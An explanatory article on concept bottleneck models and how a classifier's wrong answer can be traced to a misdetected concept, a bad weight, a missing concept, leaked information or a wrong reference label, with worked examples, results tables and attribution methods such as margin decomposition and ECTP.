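# Concept bottleneck models and tracing errors to individual concepts

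## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts a list of attributes that people have words for, called concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the narrowness of a knee joint. It then computes its answer from those concepts alone, which makes them a bottleneck between the input and the answer. An ordinary image classifier has no such stage, and the numbers it computes between the pixels and the label have no names.

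Researchers built classifiers of this sort for faces and animals around 2009, before they had this name, but networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon beat them on accuracy. The present form and name come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), and the literature has grown fast since. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers two works from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of all the works it covers deal only with images.

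### From a photograph to a species

Given a photograph x of a raven, the concept detector g produces a row of numbers called concept scores. Each score measures how strongly the image indicates one concept, such as black wings, a black bill or a large body. The label predictor f, which is usually much smaller than g, turns the scores into an answer y. The whole model is y = f(g(x)).

In most published models, f is a single linear layer with one weight for each pair of concept and species. To score a species, it multiplies each concept score by the matching weight and adds up the products, plus a constant that the example below leaves out. The model predicts the species with the highest total. In the example, which uses invented numbers, the model mistakes the raven for a crow.

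| Concept | Score | Weight for raven | Contribution to raven | Weight for crow | Contribution to crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black wings | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| black bill | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| large | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| medium-sized | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | | | **2.3** | | **3.8** |

Wings and bill add the same amount to both species, so the difference comes from size. "Medium-sized" adds 2.1 points for the crow, while "large" adds only 0.6 for the raven. Each contribution is a concept's weight times its score, and the total is the sum of the contributions, so the table shows the model's actual computation for this last step, not an estimate made afterwards. A label predictor with several layers doesn't allow this breakdown, because the effect of one concept can depend on the values of the others.

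A user who can see that the bird is large can correct the model with an intervention, which means overwriting a predicted concept score with another value, usually the true one, and running f again. This doesn't require rerunning the detector or retraining anything. With "large" set to 1 and "medium-sized" to 0, the raven gets 4.7 points and the crow 1.7, so the prediction changes to raven. Interventions can also answer what-if questions. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes one with the same two birds: changing the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, with everything else fixed, to see whether the prediction changes from crow to raven.

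An intervention changes a number inside the model but doesn't change anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the prediction.

Concept scores can be hard or soft. A hard score is 0 or 1, depending on whether the detector's estimate passes a threshold such as 0.5. A soft score is the estimate itself, such as 0.7. Some models don't convert the detector's raw output to a probability before passing it to f. This raw output, called a logit, can be any real number. Soft scores preserve the detector's uncertainty, but they also make more leakage possible, where a score carries information that the concept's name does not cover.

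### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, all of which need examples with both a label and a full set of true concept values.

In *independent* training, g learns to predict concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict labels from the true concepts. At test time, f receives g's imperfect predictions instead of the true concepts it was trained on. *Sequential* training removes this mismatch by training g in the same way first, then training f on the scores g produces.

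In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. (A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse.) The constant λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not match the concepts. As λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model. At intermediate values, the detector can shift its concept scores slightly to improve the label prediction, which tends to raise accuracy but makes the scores harder to interpret as estimates of the concepts. Knab and colleagues found no dominant training regime in the later literature.

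### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues' bird task uses CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset that recurs throughout this field. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their markings are noisy, since some people call a belly red where others call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crow photographs show black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. As a result, all training photographs of one species share the same concept values, whatever an individual photograph shows. Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that hold for at least ten species.

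The other task used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows patients who have or are at risk of osteoarthritis. The label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are radiologists' readings of features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and here they can differ between two knees of the same grade. The label predictor was linear for the birds and a small three-layer network for the knees.

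| Model | Wrong species on birds | Error in knee grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the joint model's accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary network's, and the other two bottleneck models trailed it by more than six.

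Building the concepts in has advantages over training an ordinary network and looking for them afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried the second approach by fitting linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each concept from the network's internal activity. The probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. A probe also offers no clean way to change one concept and see how the answer changes.

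In a further test, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each got 48.2% wrong, which is still a high error rate. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so the concept detector is trained on it against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any of them. According to the paper, this advantage depends on the concepts and on the kind of shift.

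Correcting the concepts was the more novel part. The researchers simulated an expert who supplies the true value of any concept on request. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups, partly because they picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in the image.

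How well correction works depends on details that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. The independent models gained the most from it, as one would expect, since their label predictors learned from true concept values, which is what a correction supplies. The sequential and joint bird models take logits, and a logit has no obvious true value, so Koh and colleagues inserted a very low or very high one from the training data (the 5th or 95th percentile), a choice they call ad hoc. For knees, they trained one joint model with a λ so small that its scores no longer matched the concepts well, and replacing those scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Swapping the three-layer label predictor for a linear one, which is easier to interpret, also weakened the effect of corrections on knees, and they had no explanation for that. The bird results are also optimistic, because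 the simulated expert never errs and every bird fits the majority description of its species.

### Concepts without human labels

Somebody has to supply the concept values for training, and for most tasks nobody has. Much later work gets them from other models.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the language model GPT-3 to list the features that matter for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. They then drop long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name, since a concept "raven" would not explain why an image was classified as a raven. They get the concept values from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space to measure how well a phrase fits a picture. They add a layer to an existing network, train each unit in it to rise and fall with CLIP's measurements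 for one concept, and remove units that track their concept poorly. A sparse linear label predictor takes the remaining units as input and has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read.

The concept bottleneck model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. It used 4,505 concepts. On CUB, the concept bottleneck model reached 74.3% without using any of the dataset's attribute annotations, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network.

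Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, build a concept bottleneck model without training a concept detector. They have GPT-3 write sentences about each class, cut these into short descriptions, and select a set that separates the classes well while covering varied aspects of their appearance. Each concept's score is CLIP's similarity between the image and the description. They train only the linear label predictor, and its weights are all positive, so a concept can never count directly against a class. With one training image per class, the model averaged 63.4% accuracy over eleven datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier placed directly on CLIP's image features. With all the training data, it fell slightly behind the linear classifier, at 85.7% against 87.4%.

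Both methods start with words and then look for them in images. Another approach starts with the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) break a trained network's internal activity down into recurring components and treat those as the concepts, arguing that nobody can know in advance which concepts a network encodes. They also add a gate that switches off most concepts for any given image. On ImageNet, their model used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network. In the label-free model they ran for comparison, 4,238 of 4,521 concepts contributed to the classification, because each class uses few concepts but these differ between classes. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses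 CLIP's image features as a few active components out of many. A multimodal language model then proposes a name for each component based on the images that activate it most.

All of this makes the models far less work to build, but it removes the human record of which concepts are present in an image. Koh and colleagues could check a suspicious score against an annotation, while the user of a label-free model has only CLIP's output, which may itself be wrong. Knab and colleagues make the related point that such methods may simply replace the need for annotations with a need for well-aligned image-text models.

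### Vectors in place of single scores

A list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. If two species differ only in a feature that nobody listed, a strict bottleneck cannot tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this with a concept embedding model, which lets each concept carry more information. From the image, the model computes two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. To intervene, a user sets p to 1 or 0, so that the label predictor receives only v⁺ or only v⁻ for that concept. The training procedure makes such interventions at random, a quarter of the time, so that the label predictor learns to handle them.

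The model was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than single-score versions on an artificial task whose concepts leave out much of what the label depends on. On a face dataset with only six annotated concepts, it beat even a network trained without concepts by about five points.

The model becomes harder to interpret, though. Both vectors depend on the whole image, so two photographs with the same probability for "black wings" can produce quite different inputs to the label predictor. If the label predictor is linear, one can still add up what a concept contributes, but the contribution is no longer one weight times one readable score. The models also tolerated a few wrong interventions better than single-score models did, and the authors suspect that this is because even the "wrong" vector still carries information about the class. That would help accuracy, but it would also mean that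 the vector represents more than "black wings".

### Bottlenecks in language models

Some language models now have concept bottlenecks too. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes earlier text classifiers that work through concepts proposed by a language model, as well as larger language models that use concepts for classification or control. It adds a design that learns its own concept dimensions at several layers. The company Guide Labs has trained a general text generator with a concept bottleneck. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that users can trace every token the model generates (a word or piece of a word) to the input, to human-understandable concepts and to training data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from three parts: a library of over 33,000 named concepts,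 a larger set of unnamed concepts that emerge in training, and a remainder. A bad token's score may therefore come from the unnamed concepts or the remainder. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within roughly 10% of that of open models that used 2 to 16 times the computing power.

### The promise

Accuracy is no longer the main objection to these models, although Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, still count an accuracy gap with opaque networks among the field's problems, along with recent models that bypass their own bottleneck. The main attraction is that, in principle, a wrong answer can be traced to a named concept that a person can check against the image. Knab and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a picture of a living room a bedroom. It gives the concept "bed" a score of 0.8, although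 the picture contains no bed. Setting that score to zero changes the answer to "living room". If all the concepts had been right and the answer had still been "bedroom", the fault would have been in the label predictor.

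## Where can the fault lie when a prediction is wrong?

The living-room example had two possible faults, a wrong concept and a bad label predictor, but there are others. Suppose a model classifies a photograph labelled "raven" as a crow. The concept detector may have scored the bird as medium-sized when it is large. The detector may have correctly scored it as large, but the label predictor gives "large" the wrong weight. The list of concepts may lack one that would distinguish the two species, such as the shape of the tail. The "medium-sized" score may also reflect something besides size, such as the car park behind the bird, which the label predictor has learned to associate with crows. Finally, the bird may be a crow that someone mislabelled as a raven.

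| Cause | What a user sees | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Misdetected concept | A concept value that contradicts the image | The answer becomes right with the true concept values, but not with the model's own values rounded to 0 or 1 |
| Wrong weight in the label predictor | Correct concepts, one of which has too little effect on the answer, or the opposite effect | The answer stays wrong with the true values, but a label predictor retrained on true values gets it right |
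| Missing concept | Correct concepts that fit more than one class | The answer stays wrong with the true values, and retraining doesn't help, because inputs with identical concepts have different labels |
| Leaked information | Often nothing, until a correct correction makes the answer worse | Rounding the model's own values changes the answer |
| Wrong reference label | Correct concepts and a sensible answer | A person who sees neither the label nor the model's answer examines the input again |

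### Correcting every concept at once

The basic test replaces every predicted concept with its true value and runs the label predictor again. If the answer becomes right, the concept errors were enough to cause the mistake. If it stays wrong, the concept errors can't be the whole explanation, and the label predictor or the concept list may also be at fault.

In the earlier worked example, correcting the bird's size gave the raven 4.7 points against the crow's 1.7, so the misjudged size was enough to explain the error. If "large" had carried a weight of −1 instead of 3 in the raven's score, the same correction would have left the raven with 0.7 points against the crow's 1.7. The answer would still have been wrong with every concept correct, so the fault would have been in the weight.

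The test doesn't show how much each of several wrong concepts contributed to the error, which requires a formula for dividing the error among them. It also requires true concept values. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-wide values from Koh and colleagues' majority vote agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Each species also has a unique combination of these values, so supplying the "true" concepts lets the label predictor look up the species, which makes label predictors on CUB look better than they are.

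When the answer stays wrong after the concept values are corrected, training a new label predictor on the true values can help show whether the fault lies in the original predictor's weights or in a list that lacks necessary concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the per-photograph annotations in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and the best identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly. Noise in the annotations accounts for part of the low accuracy, so the figure is not a strict limit on what the concepts could support. But it is far below the 70% or more commonly reported for bottleneck models on CUB, so the annotated concepts alone are unlikely to explain those results.

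### Robots with a known rule

Nobody knows the true rule for determining a real bird's species from its attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces an invented task where the rule is known. The model must classify small cartoon robots as Glorps or Drents. A robot's score starts at −16.5. It gains 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score of 0.5 gives 89%, and a score of 1.5 or more gives over 99%.

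The researchers compared two human-style concept lists. The complete list has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The incomplete list imitates annotators who have seen only six of the ten foot shapes and name each shape separately, so it has six foot concepts and none for "pointy". The test robots have all ten shapes in equal numbers, so 40% have feet that the incomplete list can't describe. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent, and nothing in the bottleneck indicates whether the feet are pointy.

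The table gives accuracy when the true values replace up to three concepts, or all of them. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Model | Complete list: uncorrected | Up to 3 | All | Incomplete list: uncorrected | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 89.3% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
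| Probabilistic model | 86.8% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | 87.3% | 85.4% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

"All" is slightly weaker here than in the basic test, because the researchers corrected a robot only if they estimated a more than 20% chance that the correction would change the prediction.

With the complete list, the standard bottleneck model was behind the ordinary network before corrections and four points ahead after them. One correction per robot produced nearly all of this gain. The knees need correcting most often, as they are so small in the images that the detector does no better than chance on them. With the incomplete list, the model stayed about two points behind the network even after every correction.

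Most of the remaining errors were the kind a missing concept would cause. After all corrections, the model with the incomplete list was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unseen foot types. With the complete list, the figures were 93% and 91%. Users could not have closed the gap by making corrections, because the concept they needed to correct was not on the list.

Even the complete list omits elbows, which the rule uses. If all combinations of parts are equally common, elbows decide which type is more likely for about 16% of robots, and a model without elbow information gets nearly half of those wrong. By this calculation, the best possible accuracy with the seven concepts is about 93%, compared with 99% for a model given every feature. Most of the errors that remained at 92.0% accuracy were therefore also due to a missing concept.

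### One symptom, three causes

The other three models in the table can use information from the image beyond the listed concepts, so they could in principle have recovered the missing foot shape. With the incomplete list, none of them beat the ordinary network, though the concept embedding model matched it. Correct concepts didn't help any of the three enough, but Skirzyński and colleagues traced this shared problem to a different cause in each.

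The concept embedding model did encode the missing shape. A simple classifier trained on its vectors for robots with unseen feet distinguished pointy from flat with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on robots with familiar feet and applied it to those with unseen feet, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four training runs. The label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet, so it couldn't use the information in this form.

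The probabilistic model represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". The model learns these two vectors by matching them to its detector, so they are nearly identical for a concept like knees, which the detector can't recognise. Correcting such a concept discards information from the image and adds almost no information about whether the concept is present.

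This problem was worse under another rule, in which only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. The probabilistic model predicted Glorp for every robot. Correcting one concept per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%, and correcting all of them raised it only to 91.6%, compared with 97.3% for the standard model. The complete list contains every concept this rule uses, so the remaining errors came from the architecture.

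The energy-based model learns concepts and labels together from one encoding of the image, and it predicts the label from the image until somebody corrects a concept. When the researchers retrained it without teaching it concepts, it became eight points more accurate, because learning an incomplete list of concepts had made the encoding less informative about the label.

### Feeding a model its own answers

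An intervention can change the label predictor's input even when the model was already right about the concept. If a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.7 and a user confirms that the wings are black, the score becomes 1, and any extra information in the 0.7 is lost.

Skirzyński and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they repeated their interventions on the same robots and concepts, but supplied the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, instead of the true values. Any change in accuracy in the control comes from the act of replacement. With the two human-style lists, rounding did not change the standard model's accuracy. Supplying the true values raised it by 25 to 28 percentage points on the corrected robots, so wrong concept values were the problem in these cases.

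The results were very different for three automated lists, all used with the label-free bottleneck model. One was the incomplete list with values from CLIP, one had concepts written by a language model, and one had single words ranked by CLIP.

| Concept list | Change with true values | Change with own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete list, values from CLIP | −14.7 points | −11.3 points |
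| Written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

Replacing the model's concept scores with true values made it worse, and replacing them with its own rounded answers did about the same damage. The researchers conclude that these models rely on leaked information, which any intervention destroys. That is plausible, but rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept. Some of the loss may also come from extreme inputs, since the researchers replaced the label-free model's scores with 5th or 95th percentile values, as Koh and colleagues did with logits.

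The same pattern appeared with real images. On Derm7pt, a set of skin photographs with seven concepts marked by clinicians, correcting every concept raised a standard model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, while a label-free model's went from 69.7% to 68.8%. On 25 bird species from CUB, in a single training run, the standard model's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% and the label-free model's fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. A user who applied the basic test to the label-free bird model would see many correct answers become wrong after correcting the concepts, and might wrongly blame the corrections.

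Other tests for leakage compare whole models instead of single answers. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats any accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve with the true concepts as leakage. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also inserts deliberately wrong values, which should reduce accuracy more in a model that uses its concepts than in one that bypasses them. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings. Models whose detector and label predictor are both linear still exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, so the meaning of the concepts can't have mattered much.

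Missing concepts and leakage often occur together, because a model with a short list of concepts gains the most from extra information. For *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which has very little leakage, reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and still responded well to corrections, but only because its training penalised wrong answers given the true concepts. Some other leaky models hardly responded to corrections with the short list of concepts, although they did with the full list. A model that doesn't respond to corrections may therefore have both missing concepts and leakage.

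### Weights that are wrong

A wrong weight on a concept can go unnoticed when the concept's detector is inaccurate. In the robot task, knees count against being a Glorp. But both types can have knees, so a designer might plausibly require that knees never count against a Glorp. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed this constraint, the weight went to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, which a routine check would accept. On test images, before any concepts were corrected, the constrained model was more accurate than the original because it ignored a concept that its detector could only guess. Correcting every concept to its true value raised the constrained model's accuracy by one or two points and the original's by about eight, so the original ended up more accurate. A user would see this fault when correcting the knees concept had no effect on the answer.

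Bad training data can also distort the weights. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrupted the annotations that they used to train models on CUB. They then corrected every concept at test time:

| Corrupted training annotations | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

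The model trained with 40% noise had only 4.0% accuracy before correction, so supplying the true concepts fixed the predictions for about half of the birds and left nearly half wrong. A concept list that is too short can't explain the remaining errors, because the label predictor trained on clean data identified almost every bird from the same values (with the help of the lookup effect described above). The fault therefore lies in the label predictor trained with noise. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was among the most influential concepts in the clean model but had very little weight after training with 40% noise.

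A correction at test time doesn't repair such weights. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that a model that has learned to rely on the wrong concepts will repeat the error on the next input.

### Correctors with equal accuracy

In practice, the "true" values come from a person or another model, and either can be wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that was given a larger image of each robot. Both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Yet the expert's corrections gave the standard bottleneck model 42% of the possible gain, and the language model's gave it only 11%.

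The difference was due to the knees. The expert was right 80% of the time on every concept, while the language model was right on knees only half the time, no better than chance. With the complete list and one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6% with the expert and 83.9% with the language model, below the 84.5% without any correction. When their answers on knees alone were swapped, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model. Swapping their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for finding faults, since its errors may be on the same concept that the detector gets wrong.

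### How small detection errors add up

The same researchers built a task in which a single wrong concept can change the answer. The model is given an image of a completed Sudoku board, partly handwritten, and must predict whether the solution is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that group contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true, so if the model wrongly predicts that even one is false, it should classify a valid board as invalid.

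Suppose each of the 27 concepts is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 are right is (1 − e)^27, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^27. If each concept is 97.5% accurate, e is 0.025 and 0.975^27 is about 0.505, so about 49.5% of boards have at least one wrong concept.

| Image resolution | Accuracy per concept | Boards with a wrong concept, if errors were independent | Boards with a wrong concept, measured |
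|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels per cell | 97.5% | 49.5% | 25.4% |
| 10 pixels per cell | 92.3% | 88.5% | 58.7% |

The measured shares are lower because the errors cluster. The model first reads the digits, and one misread digit can cause errors in a row, a column and a block together. These figures imply that boards with any error had an average of two to three wrong concepts at the higher resolution and three to four at the lower. Someone tracing such an error would find several wrong concepts whose common cause, the misread digit, isn't on the concept list.

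Each model could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. The standard bottleneck model handled 79.8% of the boards on its own at the higher resolution and 58.8% at the lower. An ordinary network handled less than 5% at either resolution.

When a person verified up to three concepts on each undecided board, the share of boards that the model could decide at the higher resolution rose to 84.0%. But even with all 27 concepts verified, 41.6% of the initially undecided boards remained undecided. This is the all-concepts-corrected test again, and it shows a fault in the label predictor. On average, the label predictor gave boards with two violated constraints an 89% probability of being valid, although a single violation makes a board invalid. A weighted sum can represent this rule only if one violation outweighs 26 satisfied constraints, and training had not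 produced such weights.

Most bottleneck models tolerate more concept errors. In Park and colleagues' bird model with clean training data, 3.5% of the 112 concept values were wrong, or about four per bird, yet the model identified 74.3% of the birds correctly. Most of those errors were too small to matter or cancelled out. So when a model gets both a concept and the final answer wrong, the concept error may not have caused the wrong answer.

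### When the reference label is wrong

A wrong reference label looks much like a wrong weight, because in both cases the model's answer still disagrees with the label after every concept is corrected. But when the label is wrong, the answer is right. For a Sudoku board, applying the rules shows whether the answer is right, but for a photograph, someone who hasn't seen the first label has to label it again.

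A prediction can disagree with the label even when the model has made no mistake. In the robot task, about 8% of robots have a score of 0.5 or −0.5, and 11% of these get the less likely label by chance. Even a model that applied the exact rule would therefore appear to be wrong on nearly 1% of all robots.

Wrong labels in the training data can cause errors, though a bottleneck offers some protection. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in the Sudoku task, an ordinary network lost about twenty points of accuracy and a bottleneck model lost about five. A bottleneck model with the validity rule built in, instead of a learned label predictor, lost no accuracy. In bird classification, Park and colleagues found that corrupting only the concept annotations did almost as much damage as corrupting the species labels as well.

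## How is a single error assigned to individual concepts?

Suppose a model misclassifies a bird but would classify it correctly if given all the true concept values. The concept detector often gets several concepts wrong in the same image, and some of those mistakes are harmless. If the label predictor is linear, simple algebra gives each concept's exact share of the error. The concept with the largest share is often the one to correct, but the error doesn't always come from a single concept.

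### Dividing the margin

A linear label predictor gives each class a total of b + Σ wᵢĉᵢ. Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score of concept i, wᵢ is the class's weight for that concept, and b is a constant called the bias. The margin M is the total of the wrongly predicted class minus the total of the true class, so it is positive when the model errs. Let dᵢ be the wrong class's weight for concept i minus the true class's weight, and let β be the difference between their biases. Then

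M = β + Σ dᵢĉᵢ.

A perfect detector would have supplied the true values cᵢ, and the margin would have been M* = β + Σ dᵢcᵢ. Subtracting this equation from the first gives

M = M* + Σ dᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ).

Each term in the last sum is the error in one concept's score multiplied by the difference between the two classes' weights for that concept, so even a large error has no effect on the margin if the two weights are equal.

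The following example uses invented numbers. The bird has a striped chest and a white throat, but no crest and no plain sides. The bias difference β is 0.5.

| Concept | dᵢ | True value | Predicted score | Raw contribution, dᵢĉᵢ | Share of the error, dᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ) | Margin after correcting only this concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.35 |
| white throat | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.15 |
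| crested head | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| plain sides | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.85 |

Replacing the true concepts with the predicted scores raises the margin from 0.5 − 3 + 1 = −1.5 to 2.05, which changes the model's answer from right to wrong. The missed stripes account for 2.4 of this 3.55 increase. Correcting the stripes alone makes the margin negative and the answer right again.

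If M* had been positive, correcting every concept would not have repaired the answer. Because the division compares only two classes, a correction can put the true class ahead of the predicted one while a third class overtakes both. A user therefore still has to rerun the label predictor to confirm a repair.

Most attribution methods use part of this formula or extend it to cases where it doesn't apply. They differ in how much they need to know:

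| Method | Needs true concept values | Needs the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the margin | No | Yes |
| Correcting one concept at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Expected Change in Target Prediction | No | No |
| Greedy search with assumed concept values | No | Yes |
| Shapley values measured from the true concepts | Yes | Yes |

### The largest contribution

The simplest method ranks concepts by dᵢĉᵢ, the amount each adds to the margin. Many models make these contributions easy to read. For example, *FaCT* (2025) splits each class's score into concept contributions and compares them across classes to examine a misclassified image.

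In the example, this ranking puts plain sides first, with 1.2. Correcting that concept leaves a margin of 0.85, so the answer stays wrong. The striped chest, which caused most of the error, comes last, with −0.6, because its score was mistakenly low and a low score makes a small contribution whatever its weight.

The ranking also depends on how the designer phrased the concept. If the list contained "unstriped chest" instead, the score would be 0.8, the weight difference would be 3 and the bias difference would be −2.5. The model would compute the same margin, but the chest concept would contribute 2.4 and rank first. The concept's share of the error would be 2.4 under either name. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that measuring contributions from zero can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. *The Many Shapley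 Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists as a requirement that attributions not depend on a feature's zero point or units. For example, a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model that standardises its concept scores before the linear layer, so zero stands for an average score instead of an absent concept. Standardising makes the contributions easier to compare, but an average score can still be wrong for a particular bird.

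A contribution helps explain how the model reached its answer, but to find a mistake, a user also has to know what the score should have been.

### Correcting one concept at a time

If the true values are available, a user can replace one concept's score with its true value, rerun the label predictor, restore the score and repeat this for the next concept. For a linear predictor, the drop in the margin equals the concept's share of the error, as in the last two columns of the table. The test also works for a label predictor with several layers, but the drops may not add up to the total error.

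Correcting a real mistake can make the output worse. In the example, correcting the white throat from 0.9 to 1 raises the margin to 2.15, because the low score favoured the true class. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports the same effect in a modular image-captioning system. Its visual detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When the list of objects was corrected, the language component gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

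The test also depends on the "true" values being correct. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) took bird images from CUB for which the detector had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. They then followed the common practice of setting a concept to 0 when the annotator was unsure, for example because the wing was out of sight. The error rate rose as they intervened on more concepts, reaching more than seven times the rate without intervention. A black tern has black wings even when a photograph hides them, so a user who treats "not visible" as "absent" will blame concepts that the model got right.

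### Expected Change in Target Prediction

A user often doesn't know the true values and wants to check as few concepts as possible. Shin and colleagues' Expected Change in Target Prediction (ECTP) estimates which check would change the answer most. For each concept, it sets the score first to 0 and then to 1 and measures how far the predicted class probabilities move. It then averages the two movements, using the detector's own probability for the concept:

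ECTPᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the original set of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

If the two species in the example are the only classes, the logistic function turns the margin of 2.05 into an 88.6% probability for the wrong species.

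| Concept | Predicted score | Probability of wrong species if set to 0 | If set to 1 | ECTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 0.2 | 93.4% | 41.3% | 0.140 |
| white throat | 0.9 | 76.0% | 89.6% | 0.007 |
| crested head | 0.1 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 0.001 |
| plain sides | 0.6 | 70.1% | 94.5% | 0.062 |

ECTP ranks the striped chest first without using its true value. The detector gives stripes only a 20% chance, but their presence would change the answer enough to make them worth checking.

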